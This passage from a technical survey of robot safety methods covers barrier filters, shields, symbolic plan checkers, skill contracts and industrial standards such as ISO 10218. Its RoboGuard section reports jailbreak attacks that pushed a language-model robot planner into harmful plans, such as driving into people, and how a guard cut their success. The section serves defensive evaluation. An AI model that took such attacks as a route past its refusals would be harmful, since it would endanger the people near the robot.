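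Suppose the monitor checks the toy arm ten times a second and the backup is full braking. If the policy commands a steady 0.8 metres per second, the arm will travel 8 cm before the next check and would then need 16 cm to stop. The monitor therefore approves the command only if the arm is at least 24 cm from the boundary. With a gain of 10, the barrier filter also begins to intervene at 24 cm, but more gently. At 20 cm and the same speed, it requires only half the arm's braking power, whereas Simplex applies all of it. However, Simplex doesn't require engineers to find a formula for h, only a backup and a set of states in which they have proved that it works.

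That set can be much smaller than the largest safe set, and the backup then takes over more often than necessary. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), by Anderson, Verma and colleagues, presents REVEL, a method that improves the backup while the policy learns. A program can verify the backup, which is a list of simple linear rules, each for one region of the state space. They call the backup a shield, although it does not come from a finite model. It comes with an invariant, a set of states that includes all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the backup never leaves. The network's action goes ahead only if every state that could follow it, according to a worst-case model, lies inside the invariant.

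Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the current backup.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the monitor switched on.
3. Search for a new set of linear rules that comes as close as possible to the improved behaviour and that the verifier can still prove safe, then compute its invariant.

The network's copy of the backup does not have to be exact, because the monitor checks every action. No step requires verifying the network, which matters because, according to Anderson and colleagues, the best verifiers of the time could not verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour.

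REVEL was tested on ten simulated control problems. Two standard learning algorithms, one designed for safety, each violated the safety rules in eight of the ten. On the pendulum problem, the algorithm designed for safety averaged 9,906 violations per training run. REVEL guaranteed no violations under its model, and on seven problems it performed about as well as or better than the ordinary algorithm. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed backup on four problems. In a car-following task, the car with the fixed backup slowed earliest, while REVEL's car got closer to the car ahead without crashing.

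Computing new backups took an average of 87% of the training time on eight of the ten problems. REVEL also needs a handmade initial backup and a worst-case model, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand for each problem. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called it "very unrealistic" to assume such a model for real-world problems. Another asked whether linear rules would work with many state variables, since the number of regions could become very large.

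### Learning the barrier itself

When nobody can derive a barrier by hand and a grid would be too large, researchers can train a neural network to represent h. Training penalises the network wherever h is positive in an unsafe state or no command satisfies the barrier condition. The trained network is only a candidate barrier, because training checks a finite sample of states and the theorem requires the conditions to hold in every state.

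To prove that the candidate is a barrier function, a verifier must establish that h is negative in every unsafe state and that wherever h ≥ 0, some available command achieves dh/dt ≥ −α(h). If commands enter the model linearly and each motor has its own limits, the command that maximizes dh/dt sets every motor to one of its limits, so the verifier can calculate it directly. Bounding the network's output and slope over whole regions of states is the hard part. Where a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the region and tries again, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the developers can add that state to the training data, retrain the network, and verify it again. The proof also needs an explicit model of how the robot moves.

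*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a test of two barrier networks on a delivery robot that drives at constant speed. Both networks were trained only on synthetic warehouse data. With either one, the robot completed all ten obstacle courses, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. Ten successful runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the calculation used earlier for statistical guarantees. In the recordings, h also occasionally dipped slightly below zero, where the guarantee does not apply. The robot hit nothing because its developers had enlarged the obstacles in the model and the filter quickly corrected the motion. Other researchers learn the model as well as the barrier, as in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026). This makes it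 even harder to say what a proof would cover.

### Errors in the model, sampling and delay

All these guarantees rely on the model f. Suppose the gripper approaches up to 0.05 metres per second faster than commanded. With a gain of 10, the filter then ensures only that dh/dt ≥ −10h − 0.05, and the gripper can end up 5 mm beyond the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under bounded disturbances, the robot stays within a somewhat larger set than the original. If engineers know the bound, they can subtract it from the permitted speed. The rule becomes v ≤ 10h − 0.05, which keeps the gripper on the right side of the boundary but requires it to stop approaching when it is 5 mm away.

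Often nobody knows the bound precisely. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, use a stricter condition with an adjustable margin:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h + ‖∇h‖²/c.

The filter computes dh/dt from the model, and a smaller c makes it more cautious. If the real velocity differs from the commanded one by at most δ, the true dh/dt can be lower than the model's by up to ‖∇h‖·δ. Completing the square shows that ‖∇h‖²/c − ‖∇h‖·δ is never less than −cδ²/4, so h cannot fall below −cδ²/(4k). The worst possible intrusion is therefore proportional to c and to the square of δ. The filter can run without a value for δ, but calculating this bound requires one.

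Lee and colleagues tested the margin on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints that weighs about 100 kg. In simulation, they made its limbs 20% heavier than the controller assumed and had its hands trace circles that would have passed through its torso. An ordinary barrier filter prevented about half the collisions, whatever its gain. With c = 10 and a gain of up to 30 per second, there were no collisions. At higher gains, the commands became jerky near the boundary and collisions returned.

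On the real robot, a person steered the hands by remote control to move paper cups past an obstacle. The filter kept the hand clear in all four attempts with c = 30 but failed in all three with c = 50, where the spheres representing the hand and the obstacle overlapped by up to 8 cm. The same theorem covers both settings, but it guarantees only that the intrusion has a limit, so an 8 cm overlap does not contradict it. The experimenters found the working value of c by tuning.

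Computers also issue commands at intervals, while the barrier condition assumes continuous control. At 5 cm from the boundary, the basic filter permits 0.5 metres per second. If the gripper held that speed until the next command, it would move 5 mm closer in a hundredth of a second, reach the boundary in a tenth, and be 5 cm past it in a fifth. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a condition designed for sampled control. In its linear form, it requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − s) times its present value, where s lies between 0 and 1. With s = 0.1, the robot can lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step, and with s = 1 it can reach the boundary in one step. The condition applies at the sampling instants, so engineers must still bound what happens between them. TOCABI's filter ran 2,000 times a second, so those gaps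 lasted half a millisecond.

Running the filter faster does not help if its measurements are out of date. If the measurement of the person's hand is a tenth of a second old and the hand is moving towards the gripper at 1 metre per second, the hand is 10 cm closer than its measured position, which is the entire width of the keep-out zone. Engineers can widen the zone by the delay multiplied by the highest closing speed, but this leaves the arm less room to work in.

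### From a single point to a whole robot

The examples so far treat the gripper as a point, but other parts of the arm, such as the elbow, can also hit someone. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) choose points on the surface of a seven-joint arm so that every other surface point lies within a distance r of one of them, then enlarge all obstacles by r. If every chosen point stays outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays outside the real ones. Using fewer points makes the optimisation faster but requires enlarging the obstacles more, and with the coarsest spacing the filter sometimes found no solution.

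Wilkinson and colleagues also had to replace ordinary distance as the barrier, because its slope is undefined halfway between two obstacles, where the nearest one changes abruptly. They instead solve Poisson's equation on a map of the free space. The solution is smooth, zero on the obstacles' surfaces, and positive between them. Their filter chooses joint velocities, so the guarantee holds for the real arm only if its motors follow those velocities accurately.

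*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and measured how often it worked. The Caltech team rolled balls at the robot, which sensed them with two laser scanners. They compared a barrier filter that accounts only for the present moment, a predictive filter that plans a short way ahead, and a combination in which the barrier filter corrects the plan.

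| Balls rolled at the robot | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1.0 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Two at 1.0 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Three at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The figures are the percentages of trials in which the robot avoided every ball. The barrier filter alone failed most often against a single fast ball. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute its failures to not planning ahead and to a model that assumes the robot can reach any velocity instantly. As with the barrier that counted only distance, the filter reacts so late that the robot would have to move faster than it can. The predictive filter updates its commands too slowly for fast-changing scenes. When the two were combined, planning ahead compensated for much of the barrier filter's weakness, but the robot was still hit in one in five trials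 with three balls.

A theorem in their paper extends the guarantee from this simplified model to the full robot, provided that the controller that moves the legs corrects velocity errors fast enough compared with the barrier's gain. Where nobody can verify this, as with a learned walking controller, Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend starting with very cautious settings and relaxing them until the robot performs adequately. Caution has a drawback, though, because a filter can make a robot stop before it reaches its goal (*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, 2026).

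## Symbolic planners and plan checkers above learned skills

A barrier filter can keep a gripper ten centimetres from someone's hand, but it doesn't stop a robot from smoothly carrying out the wrong steps. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that had to heat vegetables in a microwave with an aluminium can already inside. One plan took the can out first, and another went straight to heating. The second plan is dangerous even if the arm never hits anything or moves suddenly. Because the mistake is in the list of steps, a program that checks the list can find it before the robot moves.

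Engineers make plans checkable by dividing the robot's abilities into named skills, such as picking up a glass. Each skill can be a separate learned policy or a VLA given a fixed instruction. A symbolic planner or a language model chooses the skills and their order, and the skills' networks produce the motion.

### Preconditions, effects and rules about time

Many symbolic planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. In PDDL, a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it starts) and effects (facts that it adds or deletes). For the arm at the dining table, pick(glass) could look like this:

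- Preconditions: on(glass, table), reachable(glass), hand_empty
- Adds: holding(glass)
- Deletes: on(glass, table), hand_empty

An action a is available in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A checker can therefore go through a plan one action at a time, updating the facts after each. If each action's preconditions are in the current set of facts, the plan is executable according to the model. Facts that an action's description does not mention stay unchanged. This keeps the descriptions short, but the model then leaves out any side effect that is not listed, such as disturbing a glass while picking up a plate.

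Preconditions rule out impossible actions, and many harmful actions are perfectly possible. For rules about a whole plan, researchers often use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". Three rules for the dining table might be:

1. G ¬(holding(glass) ∧ over_lap). The arm never holds the glass over the person's lap.
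2. ¬holding(plates) U on(glass, counter). The arm does not pick up the plates until the glass is on the kitchen counter.
3. G(holding(glass) → F on(glass, counter)). Whenever the arm picks up the glass, it eventually puts it on the counter.

The third rule is a liveness property, but because a plan is finite, a checker can test whether the glass is on the counter by the last step.

Software can turn each formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the plan step by step and changes state as it does. The automaton for the second rule starts in a waiting state. It moves to an accepting state if it reads a step that puts the glass on the counter, or to a rejecting state if a step that picks up the plates comes first. It never leaves either of these states. The plan passes if the automaton finishes in the accepting state. Checking a plan of a few dozen steps takes almost no time and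 gives a certain answer.

The certainty of formal checks is useful because the obvious alternative is to ask another language model whether the plan looks safe. Zhan and colleagues compared the two in simulation and found that the language-model judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. When they fed the results back to the planning agent for another attempt, violations found by formal checks raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's comments.

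### Looking up how tightly to turn a screw

Wickramarachchi and colleagues at Bosch's AI research centre use their example of a screw-fastening robot to show where a planner could get its facts. A vision-language model uses images of the workbench to fill a knowledge graph, a database of statements about objects and how they relate. The graph records a source and a confidence level for each statement. The model identifies the screw with 93% confidence and the threaded hole with 88%, but the screw's M3 thread with only 70%. The hole's thread size and its material, an aluminium alloy, come from the factory's design files, so both have 100% confidence.

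The planner then queries the graph to confirm that the screw fits the hole and to find which tool it needs, a Phillips screwdriver. It also looks up the torque limit of 0.6 newton-metres, attaches it to the tightening step and sends the checked sequence to the controller. During tightening, the controller also monitors how quickly the torque rises. If the rise is steep, which suggests that the screw has gone in crooked, the controller backs the screw out, realigns it and tries again, or calls for help. After repeated trouble, the system might suggest lowering the limit to 0.55 newton-metres, subject to an expert's approval.

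Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose a framework and work through an example in which a robot fastens a screw. They report no trial, so nobody knows how often such a robot would fasten the screw correctly.

Even as described, some parts of the design deserve more trust than others. The torque limit rests on design files and a sensor that can measure torque as the screw turns. The claim that the screw fits the hole rests on a thread size that the vision model identified with only 70% confidence. Wickramarachchi and colleagues would let the planner hold back low-confidence facts, but they give no threshold, and a threshold of 80% would have stopped their own example.

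### RoboGuard writes rules for the scene

A factory can write its rules once, since the workbench hardly changes. A robot that roams an office needs rules about whichever people, doors and tools it happens to find. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, let a language model write them. Their system, RoboGuard, sits between a planner that is itself a language model and the robot:

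1. A designer supplies general rules in English, such as "do not harm others", and a list of the robot's commands.
2. As the robot explores, it builds a map of places and objects, including people.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map and writes temporal-logic formulas for this particular scene. If a place called region_1 is hazardous, it writes G ¬goto(region_1). This model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot talk to it directly.
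4. Software joins the formulas into one and converts the result into an automaton.
5. The automaton reads the proposed plan. If it ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that follows the safety formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plan RoboGuard passes on satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. They add that safety is therefore "contingent on the alignment" between those formulas and what the designer understands by safety. The theorem covers steps 4 and 5 but not step 3, which relies on a language model's judgement. If the model writes no formula about a hazard, the robot can drive into it even though the theorem holds.

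The tests used ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. Running all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment gave 210 trials per type of attack. The planner ran on GPT-4o, which refused these requests almost every time when asked plainly, even without RoboGuard. The attackers used prompts designed to get around its refusals. With the most effective kind, the robot carried out an unsafe plan in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks. Attackers who could read the guard's map and formulas succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 such attacks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it.

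That is a large improvement on an unguarded planner. Since the automaton enforces the formulas correctly, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. To write suitable ones, the model sometimes had to realise that a hammer can be a weapon. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, the attackers' success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the theorem applied equally to both versions.

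RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one real-world test, the planner accepted an instruction to find a person and run into them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no restrictions and let the robot explore. After the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a formula that forbade the approach. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would not have generated that formula.

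### Helping the planner to find a safe plan

A checker that only rejects plans can leave the robot with nothing to do. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VIRF, in which the checker gives a reason for each rejection and the language model uses it to revise the plan. The reason might be that the microwave is on, the pot is metal and the combination can cause sparks. It comes from the checker's own proof, so it includes the facts and the rule that led to the rejection.

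VIRF also handles missing facts differently from PDDL, where anything absent from the state counts as false. If no one has recorded whether a pot is metal, a PDDL planner treats the pot as non-metal, while VIRF treats the answer as unknown and asks the user. A language model drafted VIRF's rules from safety documents, with references to the source sentences, and a human expert approved or corrected each one. This process produced 92 rules in two days.

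On simulated household tasks, the planner without VIRF took hazardous actions in 11.9% of cases and reached 56.8% of its goals. With VIRF, the figures were 0% and 77.3%, after an average of 1.1 corrections. A version that rejected plans without explaining why also took no hazardous actions, but it reached only 63.4% of its goals and turned down a third of the tasks it could have done safely. Checking alone was therefore enough to make the robot's plans safe by these rules, and adding explanations made the robot more useful.

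The 0% comes from a test in which Wu and colleagues gave the checker a hand-verified description of each scene. Their own vision system was 76.3% accurate on a separate set of 30 scenes. They warn that the word "verifiable" may create a false sense of security, since VIRF cannot protect against risks that its rules leave out. They say the current gaps include friction and other continuous physics.

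Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, check the plan while a language model writes it. At each point, their program works out which actions have their preconditions satisfied and blocks every token (a small piece of text) that could not continue the name of one of those actions. The language model therefore cannot write an inapplicable action, so every finished plan is executable according to the PDDL model. A search program compares possible continuations to find one that reaches the goal.

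In two household simulators, agents built this way completed 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks, depending on the simulator and the size of the language model. When the largest model chose each action directly from camera images, it completed 62.5% of tasks in one simulator and 26.9% in the other. With blocking but no search, the same model completed 32.3% in the harder simulator, so most of the plans it could execute did not complete the task. Most of the remaining failures came from objects that the vision model had missed, such as a fork that blended into the table.

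Albinhassan and colleagues prove that plans are executable, not that they are safe. A plan that pours tea into someone's lap can satisfy every precondition, so someone has to write a precondition or temporal rule to exclude it. The guarantee holds in the simulator only if the PDDL model correctly describes what actions do and the vision model has identified the right objects.

Developers can apply the same preconditions during training. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared three ways of applying them in a maze where an agent has to find a key, open a door and pick up a ball. Without help, the agent succeeded 88.8% of the time. Checking the preconditions only after training gave 90.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Teaching the preconditions to the network gave 93.8%. Having a separate program enforce them both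 during and after training gave 98.2%, because the program picked up the key or opened the door as soon as that became possible, so the agent only had to learn where to go. On a simulated grasping task that the agent could already do, none of the methods raised the success rate, but two halved the training time.

Only the two external methods guarantee that the agent never takes an action whose preconditions are unmet, because a network that has learned the rules may have learned them slightly wrong. Oswald and colleagues also state that their guarantee holds only if a permitted action always produces the effect that the model describes. This is easy to arrange in a simulated maze, where picking up a key is a single instruction, but a learned skill for grasping a wet glass with a real robot hand will sometimes fail.

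### A plan that passes every check and breaks the glass

The step from a safe plan to safe motion relies on two assumptions. Every symbol has to be true of the scene, and every skill has to deliver its promised effect. Suppose the arm at the dining table receives this plan:

1. pick(glass)
2. carry(glass, counter), by a route that avoids the person's lap
3. place(glass, counter)
4. pick(plates)
5. carry(plates, counter), by the same route
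6. place(plates, counter)

Every precondition holds, and the plan satisfies all three temporal rules. The third step puts the glass, which is 8 cm wide, in the middle of the counter's 50 cm of free space, leaving 21 cm on either side. The plates are 27 cm wide, so when the arm lowers them beside the glass in the sixth step, their rim knocks it to the floor.

Each skill did what the planner expected, and the glass and the plates both went onto the counter. The symbol on(glass, counter) was true when the planner needed it, but it doesn't record where on the counter the glass is. Since place(plates, counter) lists no effect on the glass, the planner's final state still has the glass standing there. "Delivering the promised effect" therefore has to include causing no other effects that matter, which is much harder to establish.

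The glass could also break simply because the picking skill squeezes too hard or the placing skill lets go three centimetres above the counter. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, point out that "reachable", being only a yes or no, can leave out the clutter on a table, so that a planner keeps proposing movements the arm cannot make. They conclude that "a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact." *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) adds that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination, as happened with the glass and the plates.

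Zhan and colleagues measured the safety of both plans and simulated executions. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, 89.9% of valid plans satisfied the safety rules, but only 67.3% of executions did. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 91.9% and 55.0%. They attribute much of the drop to details such as the coordinates that the models supplied for each movement, and to controllers with no safety mechanism of their own. The comparison is rough because the executions used a different simulator, different tasks and physical hazards that a plan cannot show, such as a phone lying too close to water. Some of the drop may therefore come from stricter checking, but that would also be a reason not to infer safe motion from a safe plan.

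The chance that a plan fails also grows with each unreliable skill it uses. If each of the six steps above worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would work 74% of the time. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore chooses sequences of skills by estimating the probability that the whole sequence will succeed. A failed step does not always hurt someone or break something, but it leaves the robot in a state that the checker did not evaluate.

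### Contracts between planner and skill

A contract for a skill states when the planner may call it and what the skill will then do, in the same if-then form as the requirements that engineers wrote for the warehouse robot. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Each skill has a set of states from which it actually succeeds and a set of states that actually count as success. The planner's preconditions and effects describe its own version of these two sets. If the planner's sets match the real ones for every skill, the planner can find a plan whenever one exists, and its plans correctly predict what happens as long as no skill has two conflicting predictions for the same situation.

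Their program learns these descriptions by trying out the skills. When one attempt succeeds and another fails although the current symbols predict success for both, it prompts a language model to propose a new symbol that tells them apart. For the plates, this could be "there is enough free space beside the glass". But this requires failed attempts to be labeled as failures. If success only means that the plates are on the counter, an attempt that breaks the glass counts as a success, and the program adds no new symbol.

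The learned descriptions provably agree with every attempt so far, but that doesn't guarantee they are correct in new situations. One way to test them is to set goals that the robot cannot reach, since a planner with a correct model would find no plan. In a simulated kitchen, the program identified every impossible goal. On a real tabletop arm, it identified two thirds of the impossible goals and produced unworkable plans for the rest. With descriptions written by a human expert, it identified every impossible goal in the simulation but only 47% on the real arm.

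Real skills rarely succeed every time, so a contract for them must include a probability of success. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) defines a skill's success region as the starting observations from which it reaches its sub-goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The planner should call a skill only from inside its region, and each skill has to leave the robot inside the region of the next. A planner that overestimates a region will call the skill where it fails too often, while one that underestimates it will reject plans that would have worked.

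A contract for place(plates, counter) could assume a free space at least 32 cm wide and a stack of no more than 3 kg. It could guarantee, with a probability of 99%, that the plates land within 2 cm of their target and that no other object moves. The checker would then reject the six-step plan because the glass leaves only 21 cm of free space. The planner could repair the plan by putting the glass at one end of the counter.

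If each of the six skills met its contract 99% of the time and left the robot ready for the next, the chance that at least one skill would fail to meet its contract during the plan would be at most 6%. Showing by testing alone that one skill meets its contract 99% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, all under the conditions assumed in the contract. Those conditions are hard to write down for a VLA, because its success may depend on the lighting or the pattern on the tablecloth. The proof about the plan is still exact, but the 6% bound for the robot depends on the results of these trials.

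The planner also needs to check whether each skill had its intended effect. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) trains each skill to predict both its movements and how facts such as holding(glass) will change as it acts. An ordinary planner uses these predictions to decide whether the skill has finished and to replan if it hasn't worked. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, cautions that the reports "remain predictions rather than independent measurements of action success". A network that misjudges where the glass is may both knock it over and report that it is still standing. A separate camera or a force sensor in the wrist is less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. To protect the glass, the robot needs to measure the width of the free space just before the arm lowers the plates, since a later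 check can only detect the breakage.

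## Industrial safety functions that ignore the learned policy

Shields, barrier filters and plan checkers all examine the learned policy's output, but factories have long protected people without looking at the robot's program. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. It works the same way whether an engineer wrote the arm's movements line by line or a VLA generates them. Functional-safety engineers, who design such equipment, would not constrain the policy itself. They would entrust people's safety to a few simple functions that do not depend on the policy and have known failure rates.

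### From risk assessment to performance levels

Engineers begin with a risk assessment. They list the ways the machine could hurt someone, in its intended use or in any misuse they can reasonably foresee, and estimate how likely and how serious each injury would be. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI, gives the usual order for reducing these risks. Engineers first try to remove each hazard by changing the design, for example by making the arm lighter and rounding its edges. They then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings and instructions only for the risks that remain.

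Safety functions belong to the middle step. TR 5469 defines one as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". If the risk assessment misses an event, no function will cover it, however reliable the equipment is.

Most safety functions have to detect a danger, decide on a response and carry it out. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe an emergency stop from their employer, Siemens. A fail-safe controller reads the button, and two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power, so if one sticks, the other still works. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. A fault that stops the arm for no reason interrupts production but doesn't count as dangerous. The detecting part fails dangerously about 0.9 times in a billion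 hours, and the deciding part about 5 times.

The ISO 13849 standard sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e, by their rate of dangerous failures. Level d corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. Demonstrating the rate by testing alone would take millions of hours, so engineers calculate it from the lifetimes of the components, the share of dangerous faults that self-tests detect, the number of redundant channels and the chance that one cause disables all the channels.

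Until 2025, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required safety functions to meet performance level d and have a redundant design. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft of the new edition, mentions that the standard would also accept safety functions without redundancy if they have fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an Analog Devices engineer who sat on the committee confirms this figure for the final edition. Redundant designs traditionally achieve this rate. A single channel can also achieve it if it runs for an average of 62 years before failing dangerously and its self-tests detect 90% of dangerous faults.

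A function at this limit would fail dangerously on average once every 2.3 million hours, or 258 years, of continuous use. A thousand robots running continuously would have one such failure about every three months. The failure would hurt someone only if they needed the function before anybody noticed the fault.

Theorems about shields and barrier filters assume that the computer runs and the brakes work. The failure rate measures how often that assumption is false. If the arm takes ten minutes to clear the dining table, it would have fewer than 0.001 dangerous failures per 10,000 clearings. In the earlier hypothetical accounting of harm, the camera system lost track of the person's hand in 15 of 10,000 clearings, so better hardware would make that robot almost no safer.

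The rate measures only whether the function works, so a light curtain can reach level e while guarding the wrong doorway. The rate also mainly reflects random hardware faults, but the Analog Devices engineer considers design mistakes the bigger concern in complex equipment.

### Keeping a moving robot away from people

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must come to a stop before a person can reach it. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* gives the reasoning of Veo Robotics, a company that sold such systems: engineers treat a moving robot as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula for the distance the robot has to keep:

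S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and S_s how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

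Suppose the toy arm from earlier, which brakes at 2 metres per second squared, moves at 0.8 metres per second and takes a tenth of a second to react. It needs half a second to stop, during which a person could walk 80 cm. The arm travels 8 cm before braking and 16 cm while braking. Adding a total of 10 cm for the three sensing terms brings the required distance to 1.14 metres. In the earlier model, where the hand stayed still, the same arm needed only 26 cm.

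The robot can also slow down as the person approaches. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the highest permitted speed at a distance S:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's braking rate, T its reaction time, and C now covers all the sensing terms. For the toy arm, a distance of 50 cm gives 0.25 metres per second. Once the person is within about a quarter of a metre, the arm may not move at all. It could hardly clear a table while someone was sitting at it.

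Industrial arms brake harder, but the person's walking speed still accounts for much of the distance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 80 cm for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) leaves out the sensor terms and calculates only 23.6 cm for an arm moving at 5 metres per second that stops in a tenth of a second. That calculation assumes a braking distance of 5 cm, but steady braking from that speed in that time would take 25 cm and bring the total to about 44 cm. Underestimating one term can make the whole distance unsafe. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a binding annex on how manufacturers must measure stopping times and distances.

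### Limits on force and pressure

Many useful tasks bring people and robots within touching distance. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it may be. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the person can move away. An arm that pushes someone's hand aside causes a brief impact, but if it traps the hand against the table, it keeps pressing, and much smaller forces can cause injury. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits matter most for large, padded surfaces.

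Engineers can also express the limits as energy. The energy of a strike at speed v with effective mass m is ½mv². *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard's limits of 0.49 joules for a blunt contact with the hand and 0.11 joules for the face. At one point in the tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kg, so the limits allowed it to touch a hand at up to 0.48 metres per second and a face at up to 0.23.

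Sharp edges change the limits considerably. Thumm and colleagues set a limit of 0.02 joules for an edge that traps a body part, based on experiments by Kirschner and colleagues on substitutes for human skin. The same arm would have to slow to 0.10 metres per second to meet it. If the hand is free to move away, the limit for an edge is 0.375 joules, which permits 0.42 metres per second. ISO 10218 also describes a reduced-speed mode of at most 0.25 metres per second. At that speed the arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for an edge that traps a hand. Thumm and colleagues therefore argue that the mode does not guarantee safety for every robot.

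*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most of the limits are preliminary because they come from unverified data in the literature. It also cites impact tests on the shoulder in which the tolerable force was about 272 newtons for a cylinder but only 168 for a wedge. It found no standard that addresses how a robot hand with several fingers might pinch or crush someone.

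### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

The previous edition dated from 2011, before robots commonly worked beside people without a fence. In 2016, a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added rules on distance and contact for this kind of work. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the standard now incorporates that specification and requirements on cybersecurity. The number of defined terms in the part for robot manufacturers rose from 38 to 81.

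The new edition divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak machines, and the Analog Devices engineer gives its limits as under 10 kg, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons. Safety functions on Class I robots usually need only level b. Nearly all other industrial robots fall into Class II, which has stricter requirements.

The old standard applied one reliability requirement to almost every safety-related control. The new one lists the functions and gives each a default level, which designers can change after a more thorough risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the part on complete installations sets a default of level d, for example, for the function that enforces reduced speed and for a protective stop triggered by a device such as a light curtain. The default is level c for the emergency stop, which only supplements the other measures.

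ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It explains in the introduction to the first part that engineers can verify only an application as collaborative. This makes sense for a learned policy that can do many jobs, because the same arm may be harmless handing over a sponge and dangerous handing over a chisel. But engineers must know what the application is to assess its risks, and each new instruction to a VLA could create a new application.

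According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Authorities therefore presume that a robot built to the standard meets the corresponding safety requirements of the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

### Where the rules allow machine learning

TR 5469 covers three cases: AI within a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people and triggers a stop; conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment; and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A light curtain around a robot controlled by a VLA is an example of the second case. Existing methods suit this case best because the light curtain, which is the part that needs a failure rate, has no learned components.

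A network within the safety function is much harder to assess. Engineers normally check a safety function against a written specification, but a network's behaviour comes mostly from data. TR 5469 warns that training data may leave out rare but critical cases, and notes that some safety standards forbid AI in safety functions. The report offers guidance rather than requirements. A fuller specification, TS 22440, is under development. ISO/IEC voting on the committee draft of its third part, which contains example applications, closed on 11 April 2026.

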